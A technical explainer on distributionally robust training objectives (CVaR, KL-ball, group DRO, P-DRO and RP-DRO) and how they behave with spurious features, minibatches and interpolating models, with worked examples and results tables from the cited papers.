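Whether this result is a problem for the minority group depends on the data. If the core feature determines the label, as the bird itself should in Waterbirds, the Bayes classifier is right in every group. It fails on the minority group when the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one. Suppose a classifier sees only two features, a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a spurious one that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. These are the error rates of case B. When the features disagree, the odds that the spurious one is right are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about 2 to 1. The Bayes classifier therefore always follows the spurious feature and gets every minority example wrong.

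Their third theorem applies to models used in practice, including neural networks, as long as they have a single real-valued output and a differentiable loss. Any stationary point of the robust objective (a point where its gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, which penalises high losses more heavily. This is because the adversary's weights depend only on the losses, so changing the loss function can reproduce their effect.

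For the KL adversary at τ = 1, the steeper loss has a simple form. Let u be the margin, which is positive for a correct prediction and grows with confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(\ell_i) = 1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-u_i}$$

Minimising the KL objective at this τ is therefore the same as minimising the average exponential loss, e^(−u). Hu and colleagues use this loss as their example of one steeper than the logistic loss.

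Robust training can still return a different model from ordinary ERM. In case A, the average exponential loss is 1.16 for the shortcut model and 0.49 for the core model, so ERM with this steeper loss picks the core model. In case B, the averages are 1.16 and 2.21, so it picks the shortcut. The theorem implies that the robust objective is equivalent to ERM with a transformed loss, and the transformation contains no information about groups.

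### When a smooth loss helps

With a smooth loss, CVaR can favour the core model even when that model makes more errors. Consider a version of case B in which the core model is wrong only by narrow margins, with a loss of 0.8 on a random 10% of every group and 0.3 elsewhere. It still has twice the shortcut's error rate, and ERM still picks the shortcut, whose average loss is 0.25 against the core model's 0.35. But CVaR at α = 0.1 is now 0.8 for the core model and 1.6 for the shortcut.

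That success depends on which models are available. A third model could predict from the spurious feature with confidence barely above 50%. Its loss would be about 0.69 on every example, so CVaR at α = 0.1 would rank it first, although it predicts the same labels as the original shortcut. A flexible model can lower its worst-case loss by becoming less confident, without changing any of the labels it predicts.

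Holland proves a general version for the tilted risk, the KL objective at a fixed τ. If the learner can choose any measurable function and the loss is a standard convex one for two labels, every minimiser of the tilted risk has the lowest possible error rate. The theorem does not apply to CVaR because changes in losses below CVaR's threshold do not affect it, so some of its minimisers can make more errors than necessary. The CVaR objective does not favour the minimisers that do better on the minority.

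With a restricted model class, the result can differ from ERM's and still be undesirable. Holland gives an example with only two linear classifiers and an outlier. If the outlier is at (2, −2) and makes up 10% of the data, the first classifier is right on the other 90%, with a loss of 0.13, and wrong on the outlier, with a loss of 4.02. The second makes the opposite predictions, with losses of 2.13 and 0.02. Minimising CVaR at α = 0.1 selects the second, which is wrong on 90% of the data. That choice makes sense only if the outlier represents a neglected group.

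In some restricted settings, the tail of the losses reveals the worst group. Duchi and Namkoong extend their example of populations with different means to groups that each have their own linear relationship between Gaussian inputs and a target. CVaR again approaches the group DRO solution as α approaches zero, because the group with the highest average squared error also has the heaviest tail. This does not hold in Case B, where the core model's high losses are spread over all groups in proportion to their size.

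### Randomised ensembles

Zhai and colleagues got around their theorem by training several classifiers and drawing one at random for each prediction. An example's expected 0–1 loss is then the probability of drawing a classifier that gets it wrong, which can be any number between 0 and 1. They linked minimising CVaR over such ensembles to an existing boosting method, LPBoost, and derived an algorithm called α-AdaLPBoost. On four benchmarks, it had better tail performance than a single deterministic model.

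This can help in case B if different core models make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten core models errs on a different tenth of every group. The ensemble's expected loss is then 0.1 on every example, so its CVaR is 0.1 at any α, while the shortcut model's CVaR is 1 at α = 0.05. But if all ten fail on the same unreadable photographs, the ensemble gains nothing. The objective still uses only losses, and it helps the minority only when spreading errors evenly over the examples also spreads them evenly over the groups.

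### Structured uncertainty sets

Hu and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the adversary. The user sorts the training data into categories, and the adversary may change each category's share of the data, within a divergence limit, but not the distribution inside any category. Group DRO is the same game without the divergence limit.

Their decomposition of the objective shows why this prevents the collapse. For a small radius δ and a χ²-type divergence, the worst-case error rate is

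$$\text{error rate} + \sqrt{\delta} \times \text{standard deviation of the error rates across categories}$$

For the example-level adversary, the second term would use the standard deviation across examples, √(e(1 − e)), which depends only on the error rate e. In case B, this deviation is 0.22 for the shortcut and 0.30 for the core model, so the shortcut has the lower objective at every radius. Across groups, the shortcut's deviation is still 0.22, but the core model's is zero because its error rate is the same in every group. The core model therefore has the lower objective once δ exceeds about 0.05.

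Hu and colleagues tested both adversaries on linear classifiers, with a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of the data. In one set of tests, they merged the original classes of four data sets into broader ones and kept the original classes as the categories. The figures below are test error rates under the worst shift in the shares of those categories:

| Data set | ERM | KL ball over examples | KL ball over categories |
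|---|---|---|---|
| 20newsgroups | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Satimage | 62.1% | 66.2% | 50.5% |
| Letter | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |
| MNIST | 22.6% | 23.2% | 19.9% |

The adversary over examples did worse than ERM on all four, and its average error was also higher. Hu and colleagues suspect that it was too sensitive to outliers. In a second set of tests, where the categories were the class labels, it beat ERM on two of eight data sets. The adversary over categories had an advantage because the score used the same categories and radius as its training. Its protection also came with higher average error, which on Letter was 34.2%, compared with 17.5% for ERM.

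Other methods look for structure without group labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) assumes that, among examples with the same label, a simple feature such as the background or the lighting marks the neglected group. Its adversary is a small learned model whose weighting rule is limited in complexity. In case B, such an adversary could put its weight on the minority but would have no simple rule for finding a random 10%, so the core model's worst case would stay near 0.4. The paper reports that the method matched group DRO without group labels on the training data. *ProME* (2026) builds its groups from the inputs and class labels. Both methods can fail if the neglected group does not match the structure they look for.

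### High loss as a clue

In practice, the examples with high losses often do belong to the minority, and Jo and colleagues note that several methods use high losses to recognise under-represented groups. Case B shows that this is compatible with the theorems. When the current model is the shortcut, the worst 5% of the losses are exactly those of the minority, so CVaR at α = 0.05 puts all its weight there. The difficulty comes later, when a model that uses the core feature has high losses elsewhere and the adversary moves its weight to them.

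Two-stage methods avoid this by fixing the weights. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* describes a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues that first trains a heavily regularised ERM model, then gives extra weight to its high-loss examples and retrains. If the first model has learned the shortcut in case B, those examples are the minority. With half of the weight fixed on them, the shortcut's loss is 1.6 and the core model's is 0.4. The second stage is no longer loss-only, because each example keeps its weight as the losses change.

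The first stage still has to identify the right examples from their losses. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) studies data in which the legitimate groups are labelled correctly but an attacker has inserted a few mislabelled examples. It proves that, under conditions that make the attacker's examples harder to learn than the minority's, a loss threshold will with high probability fail to separate the two. Extra weight meant for the minority then also goes to the attacker's examples.

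## How is each worst case computed during training?

Computing the adversary's exact weights requires the current loss of every training example, because each example's weight depends on the losses of all the others. The gradient of the worst-case loss is then the average of the examples' gradients under those weights, so training can hold the weights fixed while it updates the model. Every update changes the losses, so the exact weights must be recomputed at each step. On CelebA, this would take 162,770 loss computations per step, whereas neural network training normally uses a minibatch, a random sample of perhaps 128 images.

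The usual CVaR and KL methods compute a separate worst case within each minibatch. Their adversary can move weight between examples in the same batch but not from one batch to another. A batch with ten minority examples and a batch with none therefore have the same total weight in training, whereas the exact adversary would give them different total weights.

### Group DRO: a running weight for each group

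Group DRO has only a few weights to track, so it can keep them from one step to the next. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, each step does the following:

1. Draw a group at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ν × the example's loss), where ν is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
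4. Update the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's new weight.

In practice, training uses minibatches instead of single examples. If every group has an average loss L_g at each step, the second and third steps become

$$\beta_g \leftarrow \frac{\beta_g \exp(\nu L_g)}{\sum_h \beta_h \exp(\nu L_h)}$$

In the earlier case with four examples, group A had an average loss of 1.55 and group B 0.35. Each update multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by exp(1.2ν). At ν = 0.01, one update moves equal weights only to 0.503 for A and 0.497 for B. If the losses stayed the same, A's weight would be 0.77 after 100 updates and 0.998 after 500. The weights move gradually towards the group DRO worst case, in which A has all the weight, while the model learns to reduce A's loss.

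In Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO algorithm, a group's weight depends on its accumulated losses, so one unusual batch has little effect. Oren and colleagues' algorithm instead picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Training with Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

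Drawing the groups with equal probability also changes how often the model sees each example. If each step draws one example from Waterbirds, the model sees each of the 56 waterbirds on land about once every 224 steps, and each landbird on land about once every 14,000.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, averaging the model's parameters over all T steps of the algorithm gives a worst-group loss that approaches the lowest possible value as T grows. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks as 1/√T and grows slightly more than proportionally with the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups takes a little over four times as many steps to reach the same bound. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

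Training on a fixed weighted average of the group losses would be simpler than group DRO, but it can't always produce the same solution. If the losses are convex and some technical conditions hold, the group DRO solution is always optimal for some set of fixed weights. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a single parameter, in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but training with any fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the worst-case problem first.

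### CVaR: the worst part of each batch

The obvious algorithm for CVaR treats each minibatch as if it were the whole data set. It computes the losses of the n examples in the batch, keeps the αn highest and updates the model with the average of their gradients. If αn is not a whole number, the last example gets a fractional weight. For example, with α = 0.1 and n = 64, αn is 6.4, so six examples count in full and a seventh counts for 0.4.

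If αn is less than 1, the cap on each weight is above 1 and has no effect, so the worst example in the batch gets all the weight. With α = 0.01 and batches of 64, training therefore uses the worst 1/64 of each batch, or 1.6%, rather than the intended 1%.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed how far this estimate is from the true CVaR and proved that it is never too high on average. This follows from the dual form, in which the true CVaR uses one threshold η for all the data, chosen to make the average as low as possible. The estimate instead uses a separate threshold for each batch, chosen to make that batch's value as low as possible. The average of these separate minima cannot exceed the minimum for one shared threshold.

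They also bound the size of the error. For losses between 0 and B, the average shortfall is at most of the order of

$$B \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}\right\}$$

No better rate is possible without further assumptions. If the losses vary smoothly across quantiles near the cutoff, the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

A model that relies on a spurious feature can be close to the unfavourable case. The shortcut model in the earlier example has a loss of 3.1 on 5% of the data and 0.1 on the rest, so its true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 3.1. With a batch of 20, the estimate uses only the worst example. About 36% of these batches contain no minority example, so the average estimate is only 2.02. The average rises to 2.45 for batches of 64 and to about 2.95 for batches of 1,280.

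The bias is large here because α equals the minority's share, which puts the cutoff exactly where the losses jump from 0.1 to 3.1. At α = 0.2, CVaR averages the 12.8 highest losses in a batch of 64. These nearly always include every minority example, so the bias almost disappears. An experimenter who sets α to the known minority share would therefore get the larger bias.

A biased CVaR estimate can still lead to the same model. In case A, the core model has a loss of 0.4 on every example, so its CVaR is 0.4 in every batch. The shortcut model's average across batches, 2.45, is below its true CVaR but still far above 0.4, so the core model is preferred with either the biased or the exact value.

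Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet photographs in one test and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits in the other. The bias in the objective's value agreed with the theory, but the models that minimised the batch and true objectives were more alike than expected. The solution lost little accuracy at nearly every batch size above 10. The main exception was the fixed-radius χ² objective on the digits.

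To get within 2% of the best objective value, full-batch training also needed 27 to 36 times as many gradient computations as training with batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as many on the digits. The bounds on the bias do not require convexity, so they also apply to neural networks, but the finding that the bias hardly affects the solution comes only from linear classifiers.

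Methods that avoid the bias make the gradients noisier. One treats η as an extra parameter and trains it together with the model. At a fixed η, the dual objective is an ordinary average over examples, so a minibatch gives an unbiased gradient. But only examples with losses above η affect the model, and their gradients are multiplied by 1/α. The known guarantee for this method requires a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/α², compared with 1/α for the best method that Levy and colleagues analysed.

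That method is a multilevel estimator, which usually uses a small batch but occasionally draws a much larger one. It takes the difference between the gradient on the larger batch and the average of the gradients on its two halves, scales it up to offset how rarely it draws a batch of that size, and adds it as a correction. On average this gives the same gradient as always using a large batch, with much less computation. In theory it is close to the best possible method for convex losses. In the experiments, noise made it slower than plain minibatches, and it did not get within 2% of the optimum on either data set.

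### The KL ball: a temperature for each batch

The unrestricted KL adversary needs the temperature τ at which its weights use up exactly the radius κ. For their KL baseline, Michel and colleagues searched for it separately in each minibatch:

1. Compute the losses of the examples in the batch.
2. Try a τ halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰.
3. Compute the weights, which are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), and their divergence from equal weights.
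4. If the divergence is above κ, try a higher τ, and if it is below κ, try a lower one. Halve the range each time until the divergence matches.
5. Update the model with the weighted average of the gradients.

If the right value lies outside the range, the search returns the nearest endpoint. The search takes little compute because it reuses the losses from the first step.

The earlier limit of log n on the divergence applies here with n as the batch size. It follows from splitting the logarithm:

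$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log(n q_i) = \log n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log q_i \le \log n$$

No weight is above 1, so no log qᵢ is positive and the second sum cannot add anything.

The text experiments of 2021 used batches of about 64 sentences, for which the limit is log 64, or about 4.2. By calculation, the four radii that Michel and colleagues tried allow the following weights in a batch of 64, where an equal share would be 1.6%:

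| Radius κ | Highest possible weight on one example | Fewest examples that can share all the weight equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.6% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 58 |
| 1 | 40% | 24 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

A radius of 10 constrains the KL-ball adversary only if the batch has more than e¹⁰ examples, or about 22,000. In a smaller batch, no temperature produces a divergence of 10, so the search ends at τ = 10⁻¹⁰. At that temperature, an example whose loss is a millionth below the highest has exp(−10,000) times the weight of the worst example. All the weight goes to that worst example, so the model learns from one sentence in each batch.

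The last two radii are far apart. At κ = 1, three minority examples in a batch of 64 can get up to 54% of the total weight. Giving them all the weight would take a radius of log(64/3), about 3.1, which lies between the values tried. A poor result for the KL baseline could therefore reflect the choice of radii as well as the objective. Michel and colleagues tried the same radii on images in 2022 with batches of 32, for which the KL divergence can't exceed log(32), about 3.5.

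A fixed radius also gives some ordinary majority examples a high weight in batches without any minority examples. As long as the losses in such a batch differ at all, the search lowers τ until the weights reach the full radius. If the minority makes up 5% of the data, about 4% of batches of 64 contain no minority examples.

Fixing τ instead can avoid this, but the minibatch estimate of the objective is still biased. The objective is then τ times the logarithm of an average of exponentials. A minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but the logarithm is concave, so the resulting estimate of the objective is too low on average.

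*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with an approximation called Safe KL, controlled by a parameter ρ, and compares the resulting gradient estimates with the minibatch method of Levy and colleagues. In one of its experiments, ρ = 10⁻¹ left a noticeable error, ρ = 10⁻⁵ slowed convergence, and ρ = 10⁻³ gave the best compromise.

### P-DRO: a language model as the adversary

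P-DRO (parametric DRO), which Michel and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the formula for the weights with a trained language model. The model, with parameters ψ, assigns a probability q_ψ(x, y) to each pair of a sentence x and a label y. Raising the probability of one positive review that begins with "so ," generally also raises the probability of similar reviews with the same label, so the weights can follow a pattern in the text.

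The adversary is a small transformer similar to GPT-2. Michel and colleagues train it first on general text and then on the classifier's training data, with the label placed before each sentence. They then freeze a copy, q_ψ₀, to approximate the unknown data distribution, and train the adversary and the classifier together. Training the two directly on the original min–max problem is unstable, so the method makes three changes.

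**Importance weights.** The classifier could learn from sentences that the adversary generates, but a bad adversary would then teach it nonsense. P-DRO uses only real training examples and multiplies the loss of each one by

$$w_i = \frac{q_\psi(x_i, y_i)}{q_{\psi_0}(x_i, y_i)}$$

An example that has become twice as probable under the adversary gets twice the weight. The two language models are identical at the start, so every weight is 1 and the first update is the same as in ERM.

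Keeping a language model inside a KL ball would mean solving another hard optimisation problem after each update. P-DRO instead penalises the adversary's objective by τ times the KL divergence and keeps the temperature τ fixed. If the frozen copy approximates the data distribution p well, the best possible adversary has probabilities proportional to p(x, y) exp(ℓ/τ), which is the Gibbs distribution of the unrestricted KL adversary. The target weights for the examples therefore depend only on their losses, even though the language model computes its weights from the text.

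**A reversed divergence.** Matching this target in the usual way means minimising KL(q_ψ‖q\*), where q\* is the target. The computation needs samples from the adversary, which make the gradients very noisy, and also the unknown density p. P-DRO minimises KL(q\*‖q_ψ) instead, which amounts to minimising

$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(\ell_i/\tau) \log q_\psi(x_i, y_i)$$

The KL-ball adversary is trained like an ordinary language model, except that examples with high classifier losses count more. This training reverses the direction of the KL divergence. Michel and colleagues call the reversal a crude approximation, because the two directions can have different minima when the language model cannot match the target distribution exactly.

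The number Z is the average of exp(ℓ/τ). P-DRO estimates it from the last few minibatches, typically five or ten, so a batch with unusually high losses can influence the adversary more than other batches do. With too few batches the estimate may miss rare high values, and with too many it includes outdated losses.

Michel and colleagues tested these changes on a toy problem with 10,000 points in a plane. The points come from two domains, one 50 times as common as the other, with different boundaries between the classes. The classifier is a logistic regression that cannot fit both domains, and the adversary is a bell-shaped distribution that can only change its location. These are the mean accuracies and standard deviations over ten runs:

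| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| Adversary without a constraint | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| With a KL constraint | 76.6 ± 9.9 | 58.4 ± 9.3 |
| With the modified loss | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 64.3 ± 1.3 |

Without a constraint, training diverged, and the classifier did no better than chance in either domain. The KL constraint helped in some runs and not in others. The modified loss, which combines the fixed temperature with the reversed divergence, was much more consistent. Its mean was also 5.9 points higher, but that advantage is less certain because the results with the constraint varied widely. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two modifications.

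On BiasedSST, the temperature τ mattered less than the adversary's learning rate. When Michel and colleagues used group labels to choose the stopping point, worst-group accuracy on the validation data stayed between 50.0% and 50.9% as τ fell from 0.1 to 0.001. It ranged from 38.7% to 50.4% across three learning rates.

This is probably because all these temperatures are very low. At τ = 0.01, a 0.1 difference in loss changes an example's weight in the target by a factor of about 22,000, so nearly all the weight lies on the few worst examples. A language model that matched this target would be close to the KL adversary that picks one sentence per batch. How far the model moves towards the target depends on how fast it learns.

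P-DRO also did no worse with a weaker language model as the adversary. When Michel and colleagues replaced the transformer with a small recurrent network, the adversary's perplexity on BiasedSST rose from 49.8 to 227, but the classifier's worst-group test accuracy increased from 35.0% to 43.7%. The runs varied enough that the improvement may be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that P-DRO needs an accurate model of the data.

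### RP-DRO: a network that outputs the weights

P-DRO uses only the ratio between two probabilities. In 2022, Michel and colleagues proposed ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO), which trains a network to output this ratio directly. The adversary can be a second network with the classifier's architecture instead of a language model, so the method also works for images. This network takes an example and its label and returns a single score f.

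The scores become weights through normalisation within the batch:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(f_j)}$$

Without normalisation, the adversary could raise the weighted loss simply by raising every weight. The two networks share one objective,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log w_i$$

Each training step updates the classifier's parameters to lower the objective and simultaneously updates the adversary's parameters to raise it. Apart from a constant, the objective's second term is τ times the divergence from equal weights. If every score fᵢ equalled ℓᵢ/τ, the weights would be those of the unrestricted KL adversary, the best the adversary can do at that τ.

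RP-DRO is simpler to tune than P-DRO because its main new setting is τ. Michel and colleagues also tried replacing weight normalisation with a penalty whenever the average weight in a batch moved away from 1. This gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST, even at the best penalty strength, so they kept normalising the weights within each batch.

RP-DRO's weakness is that an example's weight depends on the other examples in its batch. In a batch of one, the example always has a weight of 1, and RP-DRO becomes ERM. Suppose the adversary gives high scores to only 5% of the data. About 81% of batches of four would contain none of those examples, compared with 4% of batches of 64. In those batches, the lower-scoring examples share all the weight.

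Michel and colleagues measured the effect on BiasedSST with three runs for each batch size:

| Batch size | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5 ± 2.4 | 92.3 ± 0.8 |
| 8 | 38.1 ± 2.1 | 91.6 ± 0.5 |
| 16 | 41.7 ± 3.5 | 91.2 ± 0.3 |
| 32 | 42.3 ± 0.7 | 89.8 ± 1.4 |
| 64 | 44.2 ± 6.8 | 88.3 ± 2.3 |
| 128 | 42.3 ± 7.9 | 88.2 ± 2.0 |

The trend agrees with the explanation, since small batches bring the method closer to ERM on both measures. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs, with a spread of nearly 7 points at a batch size of 64. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 33.0% in this series but 2.2% in the paper's main comparison on the same data set. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

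### What happens when the adversary trains for longer

The adversary in RP-DRO is a network the size of the classifier, flexible enough that it might learn to predict the classifier's losses closely if trained for long enough. The method would then become the unrestricted KL adversary it is supposed to improve on. Michel and colleagues suggested that updating both networks simultaneously prevents this, because the classifier changes before the adversary can catch up.

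They tested the idea on a toy problem with a linear classifier and two domains, one of them very rare. The adversary was either linear or a small network with two or four hidden units, and it could take up to 100 steps per classifier step. Worst-domain accuracy fell as the number of adversary steps increased, and it fell further with the larger adversaries. Extra steps should have helped if the aim were to compute the worst case more accurately.

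With a linear adversary, the problem is convex–concave, so any point to which simultaneous updates converge is an exact solution of the min–max problem. In the experiments, these updates consistently reached a solution with equal accuracy in both domains, while training with 100 adversary steps per classifier step failed to converge. Here the extra steps did harm by making training unstable, and simultaneous updates did well because they solved the min–max problem.

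The small networks do not have this guarantee. Extra steps again made their training less stable, but this time training also sometimes settled on worse solutions. This fits the suggestion that a flexible adversary is more useful before it has found the worst case, although instability could partly explain the worse solutions.

Results on BiasedSST also show that a partly trained adversary differs from one based on losses. Michel and colleagues looked at the validation data after one epoch (one pass through the training data). Positive reviews with the prefix are a minority group with about 2.5% of the data. They made up 26% of the tenth of examples that the RP-DRO adversary weighted most, which is practically the whole group, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest losses.

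A flexible parametric adversary therefore seems to help partly because it does not solve the stated problem. Which examples get weight depends on the adversary's architecture, learning rate and number of steps, as well as on the objective and its radius or temperature. A better optimiser could bring the adversary closer to the stated maximum but lower the classifier's worst-group accuracy. Michel and colleagues varied the number of adversary steps only on the toy problem, so it is still unknown how much of the gain on real text and images comes from incomplete optimisation.

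## Do the objectives still matter when a model fits all its training data?

A neural network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example, which is called interpolation. All the training losses then approach zero, so the ERM, CVaR, group DRO and KL-ball objectives become almost indistinguishable.

Each objective is a weighted average of the training losses, so it cannot exceed the largest loss, which is at most n times the average loss over n examples. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.00001 on the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. Its worst-group loss is then at most 0.0009, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 0.0001, and no reweighting can raise its average loss above 0.048. A model with an average loss this close to zero therefore nearly minimises all of the objectives.

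A model that fits all its training data can still fail on the minority group when it is used. It may have memorised the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which doesn't help it classify a new one. This failure to generalise doesn't show up in the training losses.

### Regularisation brings the differences back

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. With default settings, ERM and group DRO both reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in training. They then prevented the networks from fitting everything, either by stopping training early or with a strong ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. The multiple was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. These are the worst-group test accuracies, including those for MultiNLI, a set of sentence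 pairs in which negation is the spurious feature:

| Data set | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | Best of a search | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Default | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | Best of a search | 47.8% | 88.9% |
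| MultiNLI | Default | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| | Best of a search | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 10 to 40 percentage points matches the search rows, where each method had its own best settings. The gaps in the other regularised rows are often larger, but partly because regularisation hurt ERM. When the network couldn't fit all its training data, ERM fit the minority poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% for ERM but stayed at 97.5% for group DRO.

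On Waterbirds, group DRO did 17 points better than ERM although both networks classified every training image correctly. This contradicts the paper's claim that group DRO brings no improvement once the training loss vanishes, though the claim holds for CelebA and MultiNLI. Each test group has at least 642 images, so sampling error in the test set can't explain the gap, but variation between training runs might explain some of it.

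Stronger ℓ2 penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. Some models, such as the language models of Oren and colleagues, never fit all their training data. They keep a substantial loss on their training text, so the choice of objective affects them even without added regularisation.

### Why the weights drop out

When all the training losses are near zero, the objectives are too. But many different models can fit the data this well, and weighting the examples differently might still lead to different ones. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some settings, different weights lead to the same model. The paper covers any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes ERM and most forms of DRO.

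The argument is simplest for a linear model with parameters θ and the squared loss. One step of gradient descent with step size η is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left( \langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i \rangle - y_i \right) x_i$$

Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to θ. The example weights affect only the size of those multiples, so training can only reach points that differ from the start by a linear combination of the n inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of those points fits all n labels. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero, including ERM's, must end at that point.

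Zhai and colleagues tested this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters under ERM, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO.

An invented dataset shows how that shared solution can fail a minority. It has 95 majority and 5 minority examples, with labels y of +1 or −1. The core feature is 0.4y. The spurious feature is y in the majority and −y in the minority. Each example also has its own feature, which is 3 for that example and 0 for all others. A parameter of 2.5 on the core feature and zero elsewhere would fit every training example and classify every new one correctly. But training that starts from zero cannot reach it, because each update adds multiples of training examples, which also changes the parameters for those examples' own features.

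The table gives the model's output multiplied by the correct label. The target in training is 1, and any positive value means the prediction is correct. In the last three rows, the loss is half the squared error and the penalty is the sum of the squared parameters.

| Training | Majority, training | Minority, training | Majority, new | Minority, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, any weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.25 |
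| Penalty, ERM | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Penalty, group DRO | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Penalty, half the weight on each group | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the model fits the minority through the five individual features and gets every new minority example wrong. With the penalty, the weights matter again, and giving each group half the weight produces a model that is right on both groups, but only just. This model fits the training data poorly, with an average loss of 0.37, compared with 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero.

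Zhai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a regularised model's training loss falls below ε, its outputs on new inputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε, apart from a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. A wide regularised network must therefore keep some training loss to differ much from ERM. In the test with six digits, a weak penalty left all three methods at the same solution, and a penalty 100 times as strong led them to different solutions. Because the theorem is about loss, a model can keep some loss and still classify nearly all its training data correctly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO network still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly.

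### Allowing for memorisation in small groups

Group DRO fails in the invented example because it equalises the training losses, and the minority's training loss is misleadingly low. Five examples are easier to memorise than 95, so the minority's output drops from 0.20 in training to −0.05 on new examples, while the majority's output hardly changes. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds with the strong penalty. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest.

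Their remedy was to add an estimate of this gap to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\max_{g} \left\{ L_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. In the invented example, C ≈ 0.43 makes group DRO split its weight equally, which gives the table's last row.

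### CVaR's zero weights

Zhai and colleagues assume that each example's weight settles at a positive value to prove that the training loss reaches zero. Group DRO's weights did so in their experiments, but CVaR's cannot. At α = 0.1, CVaR gives nine tenths of the examples zero weight at every step, so if training runs forever, at least one example must have zero weight infinitely often.

CVaR doesn't escape the conclusion, however, at least for linear models with the squared loss. The span argument needs only a training loss that goes to zero, and a short calculation shows that exact CVaR achieves this. Let θ* be the reachable point that fits all the labels, and let rᵢ be the model's current error on example i. If no input is longer than 1, then for any weights that sum to 1,

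$$\|\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|\theta^{(t)} - \theta^*\|^2 - \eta(2-\eta) \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} r_i^2$$

With a step size below 2, the distance to θ* never grows. Because it also can't be negative, the weighted squared error on the right-hand side must go to zero. Under CVaR, that weighted error is at least as large as the unweighted average, so the average goes to zero too. The same argument applies to the exact adversaries of group DRO and the KL ball.

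### From linear models to neural networks

The extension to networks approximates a very wide network as a linear model, because training changes such a network very little. The linear model's features are the gradients of the network's output at the start of training. Zhai and colleagues show that, with the squared loss, the outputs of a reweighted network and an ERM network differ by at most O(width^(−1/4)), so halving the bound requires 16 times the width. The theorem assumes that the limiting weights are positive, so it does not cover CVaR, but the version with an ℓ2 penalty drops that assumption.

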